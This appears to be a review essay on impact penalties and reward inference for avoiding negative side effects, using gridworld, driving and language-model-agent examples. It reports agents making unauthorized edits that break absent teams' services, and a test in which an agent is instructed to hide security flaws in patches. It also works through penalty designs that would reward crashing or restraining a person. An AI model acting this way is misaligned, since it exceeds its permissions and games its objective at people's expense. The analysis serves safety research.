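In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) avoid part of this difficulty by assuming that the agent knows each task's reward. The human acts on the sum of that reward and a lasting background reward θ, which the agent has to learn. In their driving example, the task reward covers parallel parking, and θ covers courtesies such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. They show that no single task can identify θ, because infinitely many rewards explain the same behaviour.

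If the agent can choose any task, it can find θ by repeated halving. Suppose the background value of a rescued vase lies between −1 and 1, and smashed vases are worth zero. The agent first offers no task reward, and Alice keeps the vase, so the value is at least 0. It then sets a task reward of −0.5 for keeping the vase. If she lets it smash, the value lies between 0 and 0.5. Ten demonstrations narrow the range to 0.002, and the algorithm can do this for every state at once. However, it needs artificial tasks in which Alice can either stay in a given state or move to the reference state. RLSP's problem is harder because its robot sees only the result of Alice's actions and doesn't know which task she was doing.

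*Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) uses the instruction to select the relevant preference. Its household agent receives an instruction that leaves something open, such as "Prepare an apple", and a few recordings of earlier behaviour. Each recording may show several habits, so the agent acts on the preference that best fits the recordings, the instruction and its current surroundings. Such a robot could learn how Alice handles vases from recordings of her loading the belt, without concluding that this vase should go back. But it acts on a single best guess, so it would have no remaining uncertainty that could make it stop and ask.

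### Asking Alice

Shah and colleagues also consider not combining the rewards. The robot could instead tell Alice that her request conflicts with what it inferred and ask her which she wants.

As with the customer's meal, it makes sense for the robot in the vase world to wait for the answer, because it can't repair a smashed vase. If Alice wants the vase either intact or smashed, each step in the state she wants is worth 1 point, and asking takes one step, the robot should ask unless the odds that she wants it smashed are above 100 to 1.

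Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a similar case, without the question, in their kitchen environment. One reward favoured cake and the other toast, and both need dough. The agent was meant to make the dough and then stop, because the next step was unclear. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates behaviour under each reward, mixes the two behaviours in varying proportions, and infers rewards that would explain the mixtures. It and a variant were the least likely to let the toast reward overwhelm the cake reward, but the agent occasionally did nothing instead of making dough.

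A rescued vase beside the belt is like the dough, since both outcomes are still possible. However, every reward the original method produces leads to a mixture of the behaviours that the two input rewards lead to. If both input rewards lead the robot to smash the vase, every reward in the distribution does too, so the robot has no conflict between rewards to ask about.

Alice can also correct the robot without being asked. In Amin and colleagues' second setting, the agent doesn't choose its tasks. It proposes a plan for each one, and the human demonstrates a better plan whenever the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. With d features, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, however the tasks are chosen. If the robot proposes to rescue the vase and then put it back, Alice can object before it acts.

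The bound counts only the failures that the human notices. Amin and colleagues say that a bad plan she fails to recognise arguably isn't a mistake. But if she checks only whether the vase leaves the belt, she will approve a plan that rescues the vase as she asked and then smashes it.

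## Whether the present state or doing nothing is a good reference

The RLSP algorithm infers a person's reward from the state in which a robot finds the world, assuming that people have already arranged that world to suit themselves. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* identifies the same assumption as the basis of impact penalties. When the assumption is false, both approaches can go wrong, though not always in the same cases.

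### What has to be true of the world

In Turner's reading, the three baselines rely on different things to keep the world fit for the designer's true goal. One relies on the starting state, another on processes already under way, and the third on processes that keep adjusting to the agent. The example of a leaking roof shows how they differ.

Suppose an agent starts work in a house with a leaking roof that a roofer is due to repair on Tuesday. A penalty on every change from the starting state gives the agent a reason to keep the roofer out. The initial inaction baseline includes the repair, so the repair incurs no penalty. Now suppose the agent's errand blocks the drive, so the owner moves the appointment to Friday. The stepwise baseline then treats the Friday repair as the default, while the initial inaction baseline still includes the Tuesday repair.

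RLSP instead assumes that the state reflects what someone chose, given what she could do, so the roof doesn't have to be sound. If the robot's model includes the fact that the owner couldn't afford a repair until now, it predicts a leak whatever she wanted, and RLSP infers nothing about her preferences from the leak. If the model leaves out the cost, living with a leak looks like a choice, and the robot may conclude that she doesn't mind.

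RLSP doesn't infer that people want oxygen in the air, so an agent that pursued only the inferred reward would have no reason to avoid a plan that used the oxygen up. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems. An impact penalty with any of the three baselines would discourage such a plan, because the air stays breathable if the agent does nothing.

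A houseplant is the opposite case. Suppose that missing one week's watering kills it, and that an indifferent owner would water it in half of all weeks, at random. It would survive ten weeks with a probability of about one in a thousand, so a living plant is strong evidence that its owner wants it alive. But if she has gone away and left the robot in charge, the plant dies when the robot does nothing, so a penalty measured against either inaction baseline doesn't count its death.

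| Reference | What has to be true | Agent uses up the air | Agent lets the plant die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world was in good order at the start | penalised | penalised |
| Initial inaction | processes under way at the start lead somewhere acceptable | penalised | no penalty |
| Stepwise inaction | processes stay acceptable as they adjust to the agent | penalised | no penalty |
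| Reward inferred from the state | the state reflects what people chose | no objection | objection |

The inaction baseline protects what lasts by itself, while inferring the reward protects what people have worked to keep. The starting-state baseline protects both, but it would also have the robot stop the owner from throwing the plant away.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

In 2019 Krakovna and colleagues pointed out a weakness in the stepwise baseline they were recommending. If an agent is driving along a winding road, a no-op at any point leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it, or for destroying anything else that the crash would destroy. Unlike at the red light, where the agent created the danger by accelerating, this danger arises at every bend however carefully the agent drives.

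Lindner and colleagues say more generally that a baseline should represent a policy that harms neither the surroundings nor the agent. A cleaning robot can usually stop without causing harm, but an agent whose task needs continuous control, such as driving, cannot. The stepwise baseline has the most trouble with such tasks because it restarts at every step from a car that is already moving. The initial inaction baseline is safe if the agent starts in a parked car. If the agent takes over from a human driver on the motorway, however, the baseline from then on is a world in which the car has crashed.

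The deviation measure determines what follows from that comparison. Suppose an intact car counts for 10, a full cup of coffee counts for 1, and a wreck leaves neither.

| What the agent does | Value preserved | Penalty, losses only | Penalty, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives carefully | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Drives but spills the coffee | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A loss-only measure assigns the same penalty to all three. A measure that counts all changes gives the agent a reason to spill the coffee, and a stronger reason to crash once it has collected its reward. This is the same problem as with the rescued vase. Increasing the weight of the penalty normally makes an agent more cautious, but here it makes the crash more attractive.

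Sometimes the present state and the result of doing nothing are both bad. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* bases a set of gridworlds on *Sima Guang Smashes the Vat*, a Chinese story about a boy who breaks a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal, loses 0.01 per step, and can smash vats. In one room, a vat with a person inside stands on the shortest route. An agent with only the task reward freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, but only because it smashed the vat to get through. Adding a loss-only penalty with the stepwise inaction baseline reduced that figure to 0.3%. The person would have stayed in the vat if the agent had done nothing, so the agent was penalized for breaking the vat but not for leaving the person inside.

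RLSP might not do better here. It attributes the present state to people's choices, so it would tend to infer that someone who fell into a vat wanted to be in it.

The researchers' remedy was to add a second term and leave the baseline alone. The agent looks at the other person's position, values it using what it has learned from being in such positions itself, and is rewarded for any improvement over doing nothing:

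R_emp(s, a) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, ∅) ]

Each Qᵢ is the value of a situation under one of N random reward functions, as in attainable utility preservation. With both terms, the agent rescued the person in 99.8% of episodes. In a similar room where nobody was trapped, it left 99.2% of the vats unbroken.

The other person in these rooms never moves, so the experiment cannot show whether the agent would block something that person was trying to do. The formula gives some reason to worry that it might. If someone were about to step into a vat, the agent could earn the extra reward at every time step by holding her at the rim, but only once by leading her away.

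### When small actions have large consequences

Even a harmless default is a poor reference if every action leads far away from it. Weather is chaotic, so a robot that crosses a garden will eventually cause different weather than if it had stood still. Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty based on either inaction baseline then applies to almost everything the agent does. The agent does nothing if the penalty's weight is high, and if the weight is lower, it acts but the penalty may no longer deter it from real harm, because a measure that includes no information about what people value can give a changed breeze and a hurricane similar scores.

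Actions can be divided into typical ones, such as moving, and atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. A heavy penalty on an atypical action interferes little with ordinary work, so chaos is a problem mainly when typical actions trigger it. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts better, because it foresees more of the differences its actions will make. Describing the world more coarsely helps only partly, because even a coarse description includes the weather.

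Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had considered this difficulty earlier. In their example an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by his vote. They don't think this should count as high impact, because any trifle could have swung such an election. They therefore compare probabilities, judged in advance, and not particular histories. If X is the event that someone switches the AI on, one version of their penalty is

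R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not X) |

V_w describes a possible world w by a very large number of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If Alice has a 50% chance of winning the election with either breakfast, the election adds nothing to R.

The same method would help in a sushi restaurant where the customer comes in one day in ten. If the agent leaves the dish alone, the chance that she eats it is 10% with or without the agent. Krakovna suggested holding the simulator's random events fixed in that case, but this helps little in a chaotic world, where the agent's slightest movement changes later events anyway.

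However, comparing probabilities works only while the agent can't predict the details. An agent that knew how apricots would affect the voter would see Alice's chance go from 0 to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this and consider the AI's limited foresight helpful. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues called the idea promising but knew of no implementation.

### Other ways to define the default

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody switched the AI on. To give this world a definite probability, they imagine that the signal to start the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal.

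A world where the agent was never switched on differs from a series of no-ops because an idle agent can still affect people by being there. This difference could make this baseline work in the motorway example. If nobody had switched the AI on, the human would still be driving, so both a crash and spilled coffee would count against the agent. Without the agent, the houseplant's owner might also have asked a neighbour to water it.

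If the baseline is a world where the AI fails to start, people in that world will probably try again. If the second attempt succeeds, the baseline contains the same AI doing the same things a few minutes later, and the comparison may show little difference however much damage the AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein mention ways to make the AI disregard later attempts, but don't give details. They also propose sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is running. Any visible difference between the two worlds would then come from its decisions. This works better for an AI that answers questions than for one that drives.

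A designer could instead replace the no-op with a competent default policy. For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road". The coffee stays in the cup under that default, so spilling it counts as an impact. They add that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a safe policy for each environment, which is slow and not always feasible. They regard the problem as unsolved for tasks with continuous control.

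The choice of default also affects what counts as interference, because the formal test is whether an agent with no task can gain by leaving the default. Suppose a designer has a restaurant robot clear old dishes off the belt by default, as a waiter would. A robot that removes the customer's sushi may then be following the default, in which case the removal does not count as interference.

A third possibility is to train a model to predict what a person would do in the agent's position, and use that as the default. A default learned from drivers would stay on the road and brake at red lights without anyone writing those rules. It would also include the drivers' faults, such as speeding if most of them speed, and it would be unreliable in situations that no recorded driver had faced. Drivers brake because they don't want to hit anyone, so a designer who learns the default from them is already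 using evidence about what people want. That makes it hard to say whether the designer has chosen an impact penalty or reward inference.

Lindner and colleagues mention that an agent could treat a high penalty as a reason to ask its designer for feedback, rather than as something to avoid. The baseline could then be less accurate, because its errors would mostly lead to unnecessary questions. But the agent still wouldn't ask about the spilled coffee, for which the penalty is zero, and it can't wait for an answer in the middle of a bend.

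### Doing nothing for a language-model agent

Language-model agents act through tools, by editing files, running commands and sending messages. They can do nothing by making no tool call, ending their turn or declining the task at the outset. These options can have very different results. For example, if an agent has taken a database offline to move it and then stops, its users are left without a database.

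*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* avoids the question by having the designer name a baseline action a₀(s) for every state s. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀(s)) |

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. Both scores refer to the same state, as in a stepwise comparison. But the penalty compares opinions of two actions and not the worlds they lead to, so it takes account of delayed effects only if the overseers foresee them.

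Neither of the two main tests used doing nothing as the baseline action. In the first, an agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, spending up to 4, 8 or 12 turns on them, and the baseline was the patch with the least effort. The agent had a 50% chance of being told to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch, and was never told to hide one in the others. The second test used text adventure games, which have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was whichever option involved the fewest ethical violations. Someone or something has to judge what counts as a violation, so the baseline itself depends on human values.

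The method also adjusts the weight of the penalty, which designers of earlier penalties had no dependable way to set. After each action, the weight changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the observed harm, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η is a step size. With the η of 0.3 used in the software test and an α of 5%, a flawed patch raises the weight by 0.285 and a sound one lowers it by 0.015, so the weight stays the same on average when one patch in twenty is flawed.

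| Software test | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Tolerance of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The adjustment depends on someone detecting the harm afterwards. The guarantee also assumes that the baseline action is always harmless, because a large enough weight makes the agent choose it every time. If the baseline for driving a car on a winding road were a no-op, each accident would make the agent more likely to let go of the wheel. The paper acknowledges that choosing a baseline is difficult in some settings, though all four baselines it tried kept the rate of harm within 1.1 percentage points of the target. Neither test measured interference, because the software issues were separate from one another and the games recorded violations such as deception and stealing, not whether the agent stopped someone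 else's plans.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies harm to people who are absent. Two language-model agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each can edit only its own files and has to ask a reviewer for any other change. When the reviewer stops responding, the agents often make changes for each other, which the researchers call favours. In the "trap" tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, although a safe alternative always exists.

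The researchers then told the agents that each would lose 10 points for every failing test of the absent teams' services, the same number it gained for passing one of its own tests. In 20 runs of ten trap tasks with one GPT model, the share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of tasks in which the agent did a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%, so the share with a harmful favour fell from about 34% to 17%. In at least one case, the agent withheld a favour that had been safe without the penalty.

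It is unclear how much of this the penalty itself achieved, because the agents also received reports of the points they had lost. When Choudhury and colleagues gave the agents reports of broken tests but no penalty, the harmful share fell to 25.5%, or to 20.7% if the report identified the exact change that broke the test. Favours became more common in both cases.

This penalty works like a starting-state baseline restricted to what the tests cover. The tests pass when each task begins, and the agents lose points if any test fails at the end, whoever caused the failure. Suppose an absent team deliberately changed its own service so that an old test no longer passed. The agents would lose points, and an agent able to reverse the team's change would have a reason to do so. Under an inaction baseline, they would not lose points, because the test would have failed even if the agents had done nothing.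 The experiment could not reveal whether agents would reverse such changes, since the absent teams never act and the repository returns to a clean state before every task. To test for this, researchers would need a team that updates its own service while the agents work.
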